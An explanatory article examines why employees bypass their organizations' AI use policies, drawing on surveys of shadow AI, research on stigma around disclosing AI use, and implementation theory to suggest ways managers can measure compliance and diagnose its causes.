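# Why organizations' AI use policies are bypassed, and how to measure compliance

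## What AI use policies ask for, and how often people say they break them

An AI use policy is an organization's written rules on which AI tools its people may use, for what, with which data, and what they must disclose or check. Companies, government agencies, courts, scientific journals and schools began writing such rules after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Many people covered by these rules do not follow them, some because they have never heard of the rules, while others break them knowingly and keep quiet. An organization that wants people to follow its policy has to find out what they do, which is hard when rule-breakers have reason to hide it, and then work out which measures would change their behaviour.

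### Five kinds of rule

Most of the rules in these policies are bans, lists of approved tools, limits on data, disclosure rules or duties to check the output.

A ban is the simplest AI use policy to write. In 2023 Samsung banned generative AI tools, which produce text, images or code on request, after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot (Canale and Soulis, 2026, *Detecting Shadow AI*).

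An organization with a list of approved tools assesses particular products, allows them for stated purposes, and prohibits everything else. Four participants in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, worked at companies that allowed only AI models that had passed an internal check.

Some rules limit the data staff may put into a tool. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026) studies how people think about privacy when they use ChatGPT at work. Its questionnaire lists rules an employer might impose, one of which allows staff to use ChatGPT only on documents up to a set level of confidentiality. The levels, from lowest to highest, are Public, Internal, Confidential and Strictly Confidential.

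A disclosure rule permits AI use but requires the user to declare it. Since 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has told journals to require authors to state at submission whether they used AI-assisted technologies. Many medical journals follow the committee's recommendations.

A rule that users must check AI output makes them responsible for the tool's mistakes. Chatbots can invent plausible sources, and lawyers have filed briefs that cite cases no court ever decided. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required lawyers to certify that generative AI would not draft any part of their filings, or that a person would check any AI-drafted text against print reporters or a traditional legal database.

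Real policies mix these five kinds. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Spotlight artificial intelligence in the workplace* advises businesses to define approved tools and use cases, write clear rules for handling data, and assign accountability. Employers also attach conditions that can apply to any of the five, such as opening a tool only to certain departments or to people who have completed training. A policy can also be unclear about how much AI use it allows. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of AI disclosure in freelance work, asked freelancers how they interpreted a client's AI policy and, separately, how they would use AI in response. Both questions had the same five possible answers, ranging from no AI at all to automating the work. Freelancers whose second answer involves more AI use than their first are admitting that they intend to break the policy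 as they understand it.

The evidence left by a violation (one act that breaks a specific rule) also depends on the kind of rule. Visiting a banned website can leave a record on the company's network. Someone who pastes a confidential document into a permitted chatbot visits the same website as someone who pastes a public one, so a record of visits doesn't distinguish them. People break a disclosure rule by not mentioning that they used AI, and someone who skips a required check of AI output may hand in work that looks the same as checked work.

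### Shadow IT and shadow AI

Shadow IT is software, devices or services that people use for work without approval from their organization's IT department. Staff were carrying work files on their own USB sticks or keeping them in personal cloud storage long before chatbots. Shadow AI is the use of AI tools for work outside the organization's approved tools and procedures. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre treats it as a form of shadow IT, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*.

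Shadow AI and violations of an AI use policy only partly overlap. An employee who pastes a customer's record into an approved tool may break the policy's limits on data, but this isn't shadow AI. An employee who drafts a letter with a free chatbot at a company with no AI policy is using shadow AI without breaking any AI rule.

Both have become easier because staff no longer need procurement, the process by which an organization vets, buys and installs the tools its people use. A consumer chatbot needs only a browser and a free account, so the IT department receives no invoice or installation request. Some people do use personal accounts for work. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), based on a March 2026 survey of 2,021 US adults, reports that 38% of employed free-tier users use AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks. Agents, which are programs that act on the user's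 behalf, can do more than chatbots. A language model selects a step, a tool carries it out on the user's computer, and the result goes back to the model, which selects the next step. Canale and Soulis point out that an agent works with the user's own privileges. It can install packages, schedule scripts and connect to outside services without anyone asking IT. Any programs it leaves behind are also unapproved, so a single decision by one employee may add several unapproved programs.

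It is unclear how far this second wave has spread beyond software developers. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water operators between December 2025 and April 2026. Twenty-six of the organizations reported shadow AI, but the leaders described people typing into public tools, with no sign of agents. Senior managers may not know about scripts running on employees' laptops.

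### The Melbourne and KPMG survey

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is a much-quoted source on how often people break the rules. It reports a survey that the University of Melbourne ran with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, covering 48,340 people in 47 countries. The survey was conducted online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Each country supplied about a thousand respondents, from panels that in most countries matched the adult population on age, gender and region. KPMG shared the funding, and the university team designed the study and analysed the data. The workplace questions went to respondents with jobs, who numbered more than 32,000 by Melbourne Business School's count.

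Of these, 58% said they intentionally used AI at work on a regular basis, which meant at least every few months; 31% used it weekly or daily. Among employees who used AI, 70% used free public tools, 42% used tools their employer provided and 18% paid for a public tool themselves, with more than one answer allowed. Some employers are content for staff to use free tools, so the 70% is not a rate of shadow AI, though it is sometimes read as one. In addition, 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to, which suggests confusion about the rules.

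In the survey, 44% of employees who used AI admitted using it in ways that contravene policies or guidelines. That includes 13% who answered "rarely", so 31% said they did it sometimes or more often. The figure doesn't measure how many of their uses broke a rule. Including the 27% of employees who never use AI at work lowers the share to about 32% of all employees (0.44 × 0.73). The University of Melbourne's press release for the survey, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, attributes the admission to almost half of "employees", without the restriction to AI users.

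Only 40% of employees said their organization had any policy or guidance on generative AI (34% reported guidance and 6% a ban). 41% said there was none, and 19% did not know. These are employees' beliefs, and colleagues can disagree about the same employer. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of one software organization, 41 of 65 staff were aware of no AI policy, 18 were aware of one but unclear on the details, and 6 said they knew it and followed it. The study did not establish whether a policy existed. If one did, a survey like Melbourne's could have counted most of these people under "no policy".

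### Do bans make people break rules?

The most quoted figures in the Melbourne report compare admitted misuse across the kinds of policy that employees said they worked under. After describing rule-breaking and the uploading of sensitive company information, Gillespie and colleagues report that "such behaviors" were most common where the employer had banned generative AI (67%), followed by workplaces with a guiding policy (56%). The figure was 33% where there was no policy and 38% among people who were unsure. These figures alone do not show that bans backfire.

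The last column shows how odd these numbers are by multiplying each group's size by its rate of admitted misuse. This assumes that AI users divide among the four answers in the same proportions as employees in general.

| Employee's answer on generative AI policy | Share of employees | Share admitting misuse | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer bans it | 6% | 67% | 4.0 points |
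| Employer guides its use | 34% | 56% | 19.0 points |
| No policy | 41% | 33% | 13.5 points |
| Don't know | 19% | 38% | 7.2 points |

The contributions add up to 43.8%, almost exactly the 44% who admitted breaking policies. By this calculation, nearly half of the people who admitted it (20.7 of the 43.8 points) either said their employer had no policy on generative AI or did not know of one. They may have been thinking of another rule, perhaps on confidentiality, or have answered "yes" because they felt they had done something improper. The 44% is therefore a poor measure of how many people break an AI use policy.

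The comparison has deeper problems, the first being that people can admit to breaking a rule only if one exists. Suppose two employees at different firms paste the same sales figures into the same chatbot, and only one firm forbids it. Only that firm's employee has broken a policy, so admitted rule-breaking would be higher there even if the two workforces behaved identically. This explanation works less well for uploads, because the question about uploading company information mentions no rule. But the researchers give one set of percentages for the whole group of behaviours, not separate figures for uploads under each kind of policy, so we can't see how much of the gap remains.

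Bans also change the denominator, because people who obey a ban don't use AI and so drop out of a percentage taken among AI users. Among employees who never used AI at work, 14% said one reason was that AI tools were not approved or allowed. As a hypothetical example, suppose two workplaces have 100 people each, and 40 use AI in the one with a ban while 80 use it in the one with no policy. At the survey's rates, about 27 people would misuse AI in the first workplace (67% of 40) and about 26 in the second (33% of 80). A ban could therefore halve AI use and leave the number of people who misuse it almost unchanged, yet still produce the 67% misuse rate.

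Misuse may also lead to rules, because employers with a problem write more of them. Samsung's ban followed the leak of its source code. Banks, hospitals and defence firms hold more sensitive data, so they have more reason to restrict AI, and their staff have more of it to upload. A survey that questions each person once cannot show whether the misuse or the rule came first.

All of these figures are self-reported. People who have never read a policy can break it without knowing and honestly report no violations, which alone would make informed workforces look worse. Gillespie and colleagues add that people may have under-reported misuse to look good, even in an anonymous survey. The figure for bans suggests they did, since a third of the AI users who reported a ban did not admit to misuse, although any use of generative AI at work would violate a ban that covers all of it. Some of them may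 have used only voice assistants or other tools outside the ban, but others were probably not being candid.

In the same report, employees with AI training were more likely than those without it to report inappropriate or complacent use, even after allowing for how often they used AI. Hardly anyone concludes that training causes misuse, and Gillespie and colleagues recommend more training. The evidence against bans is also a correlation, so it is not enough to show that bans cause misuse.

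The Melbourne researchers interpret the comparison more cautiously than many who quote it. They say it suggests that outright bans "may be ineffective" and that having a policy does not guarantee compliance. The second point is well supported, since more than half of AI users who reported a guiding policy admitted misuse. People do evade bans. In the study of blind and low-vision software professionals, five of the eight participants whose companies prohibited generative AI disclosed using it in secret. Eight people are too few to show how common that is, and neither study can show whether there would have been more misuse without the ban.

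### Figures from 2026

The Melbourne fieldwork is almost two years old. Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise* gives a newer figure for one of Melbourne's findings, but only for the UK. Of 2,900 full-time workers, 60% said that their employer had no AI guidelines or that they were unsure whether it did, down from 68% a year earlier. Melbourne's 41% and 19% also add up to 60%, but the match is partly coincidence, because the two surveys covered different countries and worded the question differently.

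Henley's published figures do not include rule-breaking. The larger recent counts of rule-breaking come from companies, and they differ widely. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports Deloitte's finding that almost one in ten UK workers had used an AI tool their employer banned or would disapprove of, and also cites a Microsoft report from October 2025 that put unauthorized AI use at 71%.

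## Find out why individual workers go around the rule

Knowing whether the true rate of unauthorized AI use is nearer 10% or 71% isn't enough for a manager to decide what to do about it, because people break the same rule for different reasons. Suppose three employees each paste a draft report into an unapproved public chatbot. One has a file too long for the approved assistant, another is doing what everyone else on the team does, and the third has never read the policy. An approved assistant that accepted longer files would stop only the first, and a reminder about the policy might stop only the third.

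For almost two decades before ChatGPT, researchers studied why workers go around workplace technology rules, mostly by looking at unapproved software and at security rules on things like passwords and encryption.

### The approved tool does not fit the task

*Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviews 107 papers on shadow IT and on software that departments run openly with the IT department's agreement. Shortcomings in the official systems appear as a cause in 41% of the papers. So does a poor relationship between the IT department and everyone else, as when IT staff don't understand the business or users stop trusting them after bad experiences. Employees' motivation and their colleagues' example appear in 30%, the IT department's slowness in 21%, and the hope of saving money in 19%.

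These percentages count publications, so a cause that interests researchers gets a high percentage even if it is rare. Of the 107 papers, 45 were case or interview studies and 22 contained no empirical work. The list is useful for knowing what to look for, but not for predicting which cause is most common in a particular office.

*Shadow IT* (Haag and Eckhardt, 2017) describes what employees can do when the organization's tools or rules get in the way of a task. They can do the job without IT, use an approved tool in a way nobody intended, or bring in an unapproved one. The paper's example of the last option is an employee who uploads a file to Dropbox because that is quicker than applying for an official remote connection. With AI, an employee whose approved assistant can't translate a letter might translate it by hand, get an approved coding assistant to do it, or open a personal chatbot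 account. Only the personal account is shadow AI, so a low rate of shadow AI doesn't show that the approved tools suit the work.

Raković, Sakal and colleagues conclude in *Shadow IT*, another literature review, that employees mostly use unapproved systems for non-routine problems that the official one has no functions for. If poor fit is the cause, a manager should find violations mostly on non-routine tasks, while the same people do their routine work in the approved tool.

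The misfit may affect only some staff. One of the 39 blind and low-vision software professionals interviewed for *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* could not use the chatbot their company had built because it was inaccessible. A survey of average satisfaction at that company could easily miss the problem.

The same interviews, held between May 2024 and February 2025, show how much harder a rule against AI can make someone's work. One participant described looking for a coding error with a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud, by going through a thousand lines character by character. That could take a whole day, whereas ChatGPT pointed to missing parentheses on line 998. Participants whose employers banned AI said they had to choose between using it secretly and being slower than their colleagues. Three said they used it on personal laptops rather than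 company machines. Another explained that in a meeting, with people waiting, it wasn't practical to press a long series of keys to find a message in the chat.

The interviews show why someone who understands a ban might still break it. The rule was the same for everyone, but these employees lost more by obeying it. The interviews can't show how common this is.

Employees may use unapproved software because it is better, even if the approved tool is good enough. Klotz and colleagues quote a study by Haag and others in which people who used an unapproved system found the official one just as useful as other people did. Haag and the others concluded that improving the official system would probably not stop people from using the unapproved one.

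### Colleagues, habit and rules that nobody has read

Haag and Eckhardt point out that an employee may use shadow IT without facing any obstacle. For example, a team that coordinates on WhatsApp puts pressure on new members to join, however good the official messaging system is. Violations would then cluster by team, and another team with the same tasks and tools might have very few.

Managers can also lead staff to go around the rule. Several of the infrastructure leaders whom Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed said that executives' enthusiasm for AI made staff think they were allowed to experiment, even where the formal rules lagged behind. One of the blind and low-vision professionals, who sometimes supervised other employees, had ignored unauthorized AI use a few times because it seemed to improve the work. Staff who see this will reasonably conclude that they don't have to follow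 the written rule.

Workers may keep breaking a rule out of habit after their original reason is gone. In several of the Australian organizations, staff kept using public chatbots after an approved one became available. One leader attributed this to inertia, since people had been using ChatGPT before the policy existed. But the leaders were describing other people's motives, and some also said that staff found the approved tools lacked functions. A manager can distinguish habit from poor fit by asking a few people to do the task in the approved tool. If they do it easily but return to the old tool the next day, a missing feature is not the problem.

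Other employees don't know they are breaking a rule. Klotz and colleagues cite a study in which 80% of the employees who violated IT standards were unaware of it. Only 8% of the papers they reviewed discuss lack of awareness, so the share of papers that discuss a cause is a poor guide to how common that cause is. They also cite a study of nine organizations, four of which had no IT policy that covered shadow IT, so staff there had no rule on it to know about.

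People who are unaware of a rule have no reason to hide what they do, so they may demonstrate a forbidden chatbot to a visitor or mention it in a meeting. Secrecy suggests a cause other than not knowing the rule, although it doesn't prove that the person is breaking one.

### Following the rule takes too much effort

Some employees go around the rule even though they know it and have a suitable tool. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. They concluded that the decision depends mainly on the drawbacks and benefits of complying, both those employees have experienced and those they expect. The "budget" is the limited effort a person will put into following an employer's rules before looking for ways around them.

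*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides that summarizes the idea, adds that the burden employees perceive matters more than the measurable burden, and that it builds up across tasks. An AI rule could therefore fail because an earlier password rule was burdensome.

Rules also take more time for some workers than for others. If a disclosure rule requires staff to record each use of AI, and each record takes two minutes, someone who uses AI twice a day loses four minutes, while someone who uses it 15 times loses half an hour. If both are equally patient, the heavy user gives up first, so most AI use could go unrecorded even if most employees follow the rule.

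*Comply or die is dead*, a larger analysis of interviews, examined 126 employees' reasons for not complying with security policies. The main reason was a perceived conflict between security and productive work, which fits the compliance budget. However, both studies rely on the reasons people gave, and most people would be comfortable telling a researcher "I was trying to get my job done." Interviews like these can show that employees think in terms of effort, but not how much effort a particular employee will tolerate.

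People who find a rule too demanding may also follow their own version of it. *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (Bentham's Gaze, 2020), a post about research at University College London, describes employees who replace security advice they find irrelevant, hard or unrealistic with something else. An employee told to remove personal data before using a chatbot might delete the names but leave the addresses and dates of birth, and believe the text is safe.

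If workers bypass the rule because following it takes effort, the same people will follow it in a quiet week and drop it before a deadline. They will probably break other rules at the same time. If the cause is poor fit, such as a tool that can't open a file, they will bypass the rule in quiet weeks too.

### Excuses and fear of punishment

People can believe a rule is right and still break it if they find a reason why it doesn't apply this time. Criminologists call this neutralization. The sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza proposed the idea in 1957 to explain how young offenders who accepted the law in general could excuse their own offences.

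Siponen and Vance (2010) applied it to violations of companies' information security policies. In a questionnaire, they asked people whether they agreed that breaking the policy was acceptable under various conditions. Some items measured denial of responsibility, such as the belief that a violation is fine if the company has not advertised the policy or the employee doesn't understand it. Others measured denial of injury, the belief that a violation is fine if it does no damage. Siponen and Vance tested these excuses alongside the threat of sanctions and found that the excuses were important in explaining why employees violate policies.

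An employee who broke an AI policy might say that nobody could be hurt because the text didn't include the client's name, or that the policy mentions ChatGPT and this was a different chatbot.

Some excuses are true. If an organization hid its policy on a page that nobody visits, employees who say "nobody told us" are right, and management is at fault. An employee who says the approved tool is too slow may be reporting a real problem or justifying a preference. A manager can't tell which from the complaint alone, and has to fix the stated problem and see what happens. An employee who needed a faster tool will use it once it is available, so one who keeps going around the rule and gives a new reason was probably making excuses.

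Research on whether punishment deters these violations is mixed. John D'Arcy, Anat Hovav and Dennis Galletta surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies for a 2009 paper and found that the perceived severity of sanctions did more to reduce misuse of computer systems than their perceived certainty. Tejaswini Herath and H. Raghav Rao, in a survey of 312 employees at 77 organizations published the same year, found that people were more inclined to follow security policies if they thought detection was likely, but less inclined if they expected severe punishment.

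Both surveys measured what people said they would do, and people don't always act on their intentions. *High-Risk Deviant Decisions* notes that the sanctions in this kind of research are usually moderate and not career-ending. It treats excuses as a way to overcome the deterrent effect of sanctions, and it presented hypothetical scenarios to future auditors, who understand that they could face extreme penalties. Findings about a written warning may not apply to someone who could lose a professional licence.

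Fear may also lead people to hide their rule-breaking instead of stopping. Haag and Eckhardt expect that blocking shadow IT, or tightening the rules against it, can push it into secrecy, because the employees who wanted it now face a larger obstacle. They offered this as a prediction for other researchers to test. A manager who announced penalties and then saw less use of public chatbots on the company network would need to check that people had not moved to their phones.

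### Why people hide AI use that is allowed

Many people conceal AI use, often for reasons other than the rules. Canale and Soulis cite the Melbourne survey, in which 61% of respondents had avoided revealing when they used AI at work, and a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn, in which 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. Both figures include permitted use.

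One reason is that people expect others to think less of them, and experiments suggest that they are right. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four experiments with 4,439 participants. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out only the favourable results. A 2024 poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, describes three experiments from this work:

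- In a study of 497 people, participants expected others to see them as lazier, less competent and less diligent if they got help from AI than if the help came from another source.
- In a study of 1,203 people, participants did judge employees who used AI this way, compared with employees who had other help or none.
- In a study of 1,746 people, participants made hiring choices that had real consequences for their own reward. Those who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire someone who did.

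Other researchers have found the same kind of penalty for trust. In 13 experiments that Schilke and Reimann ran with more than 5,000 participants, people consistently trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. *The transparency dilemma* reports the experiments, which covered tasks from communication and data analysis to art. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, though it fell less when the person judging liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

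This makes disclosure rules harder to enforce than they look. Even if an employer permits AI, requires staff to declare it, and promises not to punish anyone, an employee who declares it truthfully may still lose some of a colleague's trust. Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. An employee who expects to be found out is therefore better off disclosing, but one who thinks discovery is unlikely has a reason to keep quiet.

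Workers can be judged less competent for using AI even when their work is no worse. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked 1,026 engineers to review the same piece of code, changing only what they were told about how it was written. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated their competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Beginners may also have more reason than established professionals to hide their AI use, since *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* cites research in which novices were judged more harshly for work believed to be AI-generated.

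*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found that workers followed fewer of an AI's recommendations, and performed worse, when other people could see how much they relied on it. They had some reason to worry, because workers acting as evaluators penalized them slightly more for accepting three extra recommendations than for giving one wrong answer. Workers could also choose which of their traits would appear in feedback about them. When the feedback would also show how much they used AI, they cared most about appearing confident in their own judgement, a trait people otherwise generally considered the least important. A disclosure rule could therefore discourage some employees from using an approved tool well, while others keep using it without disclosing it.

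The penalty depends on the task. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people drew much less criticism for using AI on practical tasks, such as writing code or organizing schedules, than on social ones, where using AI suggested that the person cared less. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), which analyses 1,250 interviews with professionals, offers an explanation. Colleagues treat the way someone writes as evidence of attention and commitment, and a message that a chatbot could have written is weaker evidence of both. A manager might therefore expect staff to declare AI use more readily for a spreadsheet formula than for a condolence letter or a performance review.

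Workers' own accounts fit the experiments. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) would "probably be ashamed to admit using the tools". Others would tell colleagues, but not clients, that they use them. An organization that celebrates AI may also hear only about the successes. A lecturer in the same study would not share a failed AI experiment with colleagues who wouldn't listen to anything bad about the technology.

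A one-off judgement in an experiment is a poor guide to how much a manager's opinion of someone would change after years of working together. The penalty may also shrink. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that as AI becomes standard, using it tells colleagues less about a person. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the effect will fade. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* suggests that colleagues may think less of AI users even in organizations that promote the tools.

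Employees may also hide details to keep a permission they already have. One of the blind and low-vision professionals was allowed to use AI but described an AI project to the employer only in general terms, for fear that a fuller account would lead to restrictions.

### Do findings about older software apply to AI?

Research on shadow IT may well not apply to AI, because a chatbot needs no installation, AI features appear inside software the organization has already approved, and AI leaves traces in the work itself.

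The fact that AI tools need no installation matters least. In Klotz and colleagues' review, 21% of the papers already listed easier access to technology, including web services and smartphones, as a cause. Leaders of Australian infrastructure companies gave reasons for shadow AI that would have been familiar in 2010, such as slow approval and pressure to save time. Some of the companies' databases dated from the 1980s, and planning cycles of four or five years made it hard to buy new tools quickly.

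When AI tools are easy to access, workers need less of a reason to break the rule. An employee who would never have bought and installed a translation program to save ten minutes might open a chatbot instead. Managers shouldn't expect every violation to be caused by a serious fault in the approved tool.

AI inside approved software is a bigger problem for the older explanations. Some of the Australian leaders said vendors had switched on AI features in products their staff already used. Others described staff using approved technology, on data they were allowed to see, in ways nobody had assessed. Haag and Eckhardt's account starts with an employee who runs into an obstacle and may bring in another tool. An employee who clicks a new "summarize" button hasn't brought in a tool and may not know the button uses AI. Here, the manager should first check whether anyone told staff about the feature.

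Shadow IT research is least able to explain why colleagues judge work differently when AI was used. They may think less of a report's author for using a chatbot, even an approved one, though they wouldn't for storing the file on an unapproved USB stick. A manager who relied only on this older research could mistake embarrassment for guilt and investigate people whose only violation was not disclosing their AI use.

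### How to tell the causes apart

People who are asked why they broke a rule tend to give the most respectable answer, so it is better to ask about one recent piece of work and have the employee show how they did it. The questions below are meant for cases where the employee won't face discipline for answering. More than one cause can apply to the same person.

| Cause | Signs | Question that separates it from the others |
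|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the rule | Uses the tool openly; colleagues describe the policy differently | "What does the policy say about what you just showed me?" |
| Approved tool doesn't fit | Violations cluster around certain tasks or certain people, in busy and quiet weeks alike | "Can you show me the approved tool doing this job?" |
| Colleagues or habit | Violations cluster in teams, even for tasks the approved tool does well | "Who showed you this, and when did you start?" |
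| Rule takes too much effort | Follows the rule in quiet weeks and drops it near deadlines; other rules slip too | "When did you last follow this rule, and what was different that day?" |
| Excuses | Knows the rule and explains why this case is an exception; finds a new reason when the old one goes | "If we fixed that, what would you do next time?" |
| Fear of being judged | Uses permitted tools but doesn't declare it, especially for personal writing | "The policy allows this, so would you be happy for your manager and clients to know?" |

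## Trace how the rule changes on its way to the front line

An AI use policy can fail even where nobody has these reasons to break it. Suppose an agency's policy tells staff to verify AI-generated text against the case file before sending it. The intranet page shortens this to "always review AI output", and a team leader asks everyone to give letters a quick read before they go out. A caseworker reads a letter quickly, corrects the spelling, and sends it to a claimant with the wrong payment date. Everyone passed the rule on in good faith, but by the time it reached the caseworker it no longer mentioned checking the case file.

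A manager can find where a rule changed by collecting its wording at every stage, from the policy document to the caseworker's own account of what it requires. Political scientists and sociologists have studied such changes since the 1970s, and their explanations suggest different remedies.

### Many steps, each almost certain

*Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984; first published in 1973) examines a US government project to create permanent jobs for minority workers in Oakland, California. A federal agency, the Economic Development Administration, would pay for a hangar and a terminal, and a private company would lease the terminal, expand and hire. According to the article *The EDA in Oakland*, the money was available, local leaders seemed to support the project and there was little open conflict. But after several years almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky concluded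 that the causes were "of a prosaic and everyday character", such as people having to keep to agreements long after reaching them.

If a project needs 70 agreements, each 99% likely and independent of the others, the chance of getting all 70 is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49%. If each is 95% likely, the chance falls below 3%.

An AI policy has to get through eight steps to work for a caseworker. Lawyers have to agree on what counts as confidential, the security team has to approve a tool, and the purchasing department has to buy enough licences. Then a department head has to circulate the policy and a team leader has to explain it correctly. The caseworker has to get an account, do the training, and remember the rule when a difficult case comes up. If each step independently has a 90% chance of happening, the policy has a 43% chance of working for a given caseworker.

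The first three steps affect everyone, while the other five each affect one department, team or person. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, all three shared steps succeed 73% of the time. When they do, about 59% of caseworkers also get through the remaining five. If the same violation appears in every office, the fault is more likely to be near the top, such as a shortage of licences. If some teams follow the rule and others don't, the fault is more likely to be in how those teams heard about it.

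This arithmetic is a poor forecast. Alexander's *Improbable Implementation* (1989) objected that the probabilities had no empirical basis, that the result depends on the model's assumptions, and that it fits only one special case of implementation. The assumption that each step gets one try is especially unrealistic, because a caseworker whose account request goes missing can send another. If every step gets a second, independent try, its chance of success rises from 90% to 99%, and the chance of completing all eight rises from 43% to 92%. The steps aren't independent either. A conscientious team leader will probably explain the rule, chase the accounts and check on the training, so success at one step makes success at the next more likely. The calculation does show why an organization that announces a policy once and doesn't follow up shouldn't expect most staff to have a workable version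 of it.

### How caseloads turn rules into routines

A rule that reaches the front line intact can still change once people apply it every day. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with citizens on the government's behalf. These street-level bureaucrats, as Lipsky called them, have wide discretion to decide how, or whether, a rule applies to a particular case.

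Lipsky begins with the workload. Many people enter these jobs to help individuals, but they have too many cases to give each one the attention their training recommends. Hiring more staff may not solve this, because a better service attracts more demand. The agency's goals are often vague or in conflict, such as being both thorough and fast, so workers can't rely on them to decide what to skip. Supervisors see little of what happens in a classroom, a patrol car or an interview room. Workers therefore have to find their own ways to cope. A teacher who should respond to each child, for example, develops techniques for managing a class. Workers also sort people into types, save their time for certain cases, and approve others with hardly a look.

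Nobody writes these habits down as policy, but they determine what citizens receive, so Lipsky says workers' decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

This can easily happen with AI-drafted letters. *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration is testing generative AI for caseworkers' tasks, including drafting letters. Suppose an agency requires caseworkers to check every AI-drafted letter against the file. A caseworker who sends 25 a day, and needs six minutes to check each one properly, would spend two and a half hours a day on checks. The caseworker decides to check only refusals, since those are the letters people appeal against. Colleagues adopt the same habit, and new staff learn it as the procedure. The written rule hasn't changed,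 but in practice the agency checks only refusals, so a claimant whose award is too small receives a letter that nobody has checked.

The compliance budget explains why one person stops following a burdensome rule, while Lipsky's account explains why nearly everyone in the same job might, including the most conscientious, so replacing or retraining individuals would achieve little. His account also suggests looking for shortcuts in the work the agency doesn't measure. If supervisors count closed cases and never ask about checks, staff will save time on the checks.

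In an expanded edition published thirty years after the original, Lipsky argues that public managers have found ways to bring frontline work closer to what the agency intends.

### Which rules people can carry out as written

In 1995, the political scientist Richard Matland proposed that a policy's fate depends on how ambiguous it is and how much conflict it causes. A policy is ambiguous if people can't tell what it is for or how to carry it out, and it causes conflict if the people involved want incompatible things. Matland combined these into four types of implementation, each with its own main influence on the outcome. His article appeared 27 years before ChatGPT, so the placement of the AI rules in the last column is a judgement, and some would belong in a different row in some organizations.

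| Type | Ambiguity | Conflict | What mostly decides the outcome | AI rule that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Low | Low | Resources | List of approved tools, if the tools do the job |
| Political | Low | High | Power | Complete ban |
| Experimental | High | Low | Local conditions | Limits on data; duty to check output |
| Symbolic | High | High | Strength of local coalitions | Disclosure rule |

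Matland's model predicts that staff will carry out a rule as written if it is clear and uncontroversial and they have what they need. A list of approved tools can meet those conditions, provided there are enough licences. If the tools are poor, staff have a reason to resist and the rule becomes political. A ban is political from the start, because the people who lose a useful tool want something different from the people who imposed it. It holds only as far as managers have the power to enforce it. Bans are also less clear than they look, because software suppliers now add AI features to products that staff already use.

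Few people oppose limits on what data staff can enter into AI tools, since hardly anyone defends leaking a client's records. But staff can disagree in good faith about whether a case summary without a name is still personal data, so each office settles on its own answer. Marking every document with a confidentiality level would make the rule clearer and its results more uniform. Staff also accept in principle that they must check AI output, but they don't know how thorough a check has to be. That duty becomes controversial when checking takes time away from clearing cases.

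Disclosure rules are the least likely of the five to work as written. People disagree about whether correcting grammar counts as AI use, and those who declare AI use can lose their colleagues' trust. In Matland's model, the results of such a policy depend on which local group is strongest. A research department where senior staff disclose their own use might follow the rule, while another department ignores it.

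Vague wording often makes agreement possible, so removing the ambiguity can cause disagreement. A committee might accept a rule that staff must declare "substantial" AI use because each department believes its own use is minor. If someone then defines "substantial" as more than one paragraph, some of those departments will object. It is probably still better to have the argument then than to leave caseworkers to settle the question for each letter.

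### Rules that exist mainly for outsiders

Delays and misunderstandings may shrink as people learn a policy. Decoupling, however, is a lasting gap between an organization's formal rules and its daily practice, and it can persist because the organization benefits from it.

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders expect a respectable organization to have them. When these structures get in the way of the work, the organization keeps them on paper, lets staff work differently, and avoids inspecting too closely. An agency might publish an AI policy because ministers and auditors ask for one, then set targets that staff can meet only by using chatbots in ways the policy forbids. This can happen without its leaders intending to deceive anyone, as long as they avoid asking how staff meet the targets.

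In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell added a second form of decoupling to the one in which people don't follow the rule. In this form, people follow the rule faithfully, but it does little to achieve its purpose. For example, an agency might make caseworkers tick a box to confirm that they checked each AI-drafted letter. They might all tick it while letters go out with as many errors as before. Bromley and Powell argued that this second form becomes more common as outsiders demand more monitoring and evaluation. An agency that adds the box after a scandal could therefore report perfect compliance without protecting claimants.

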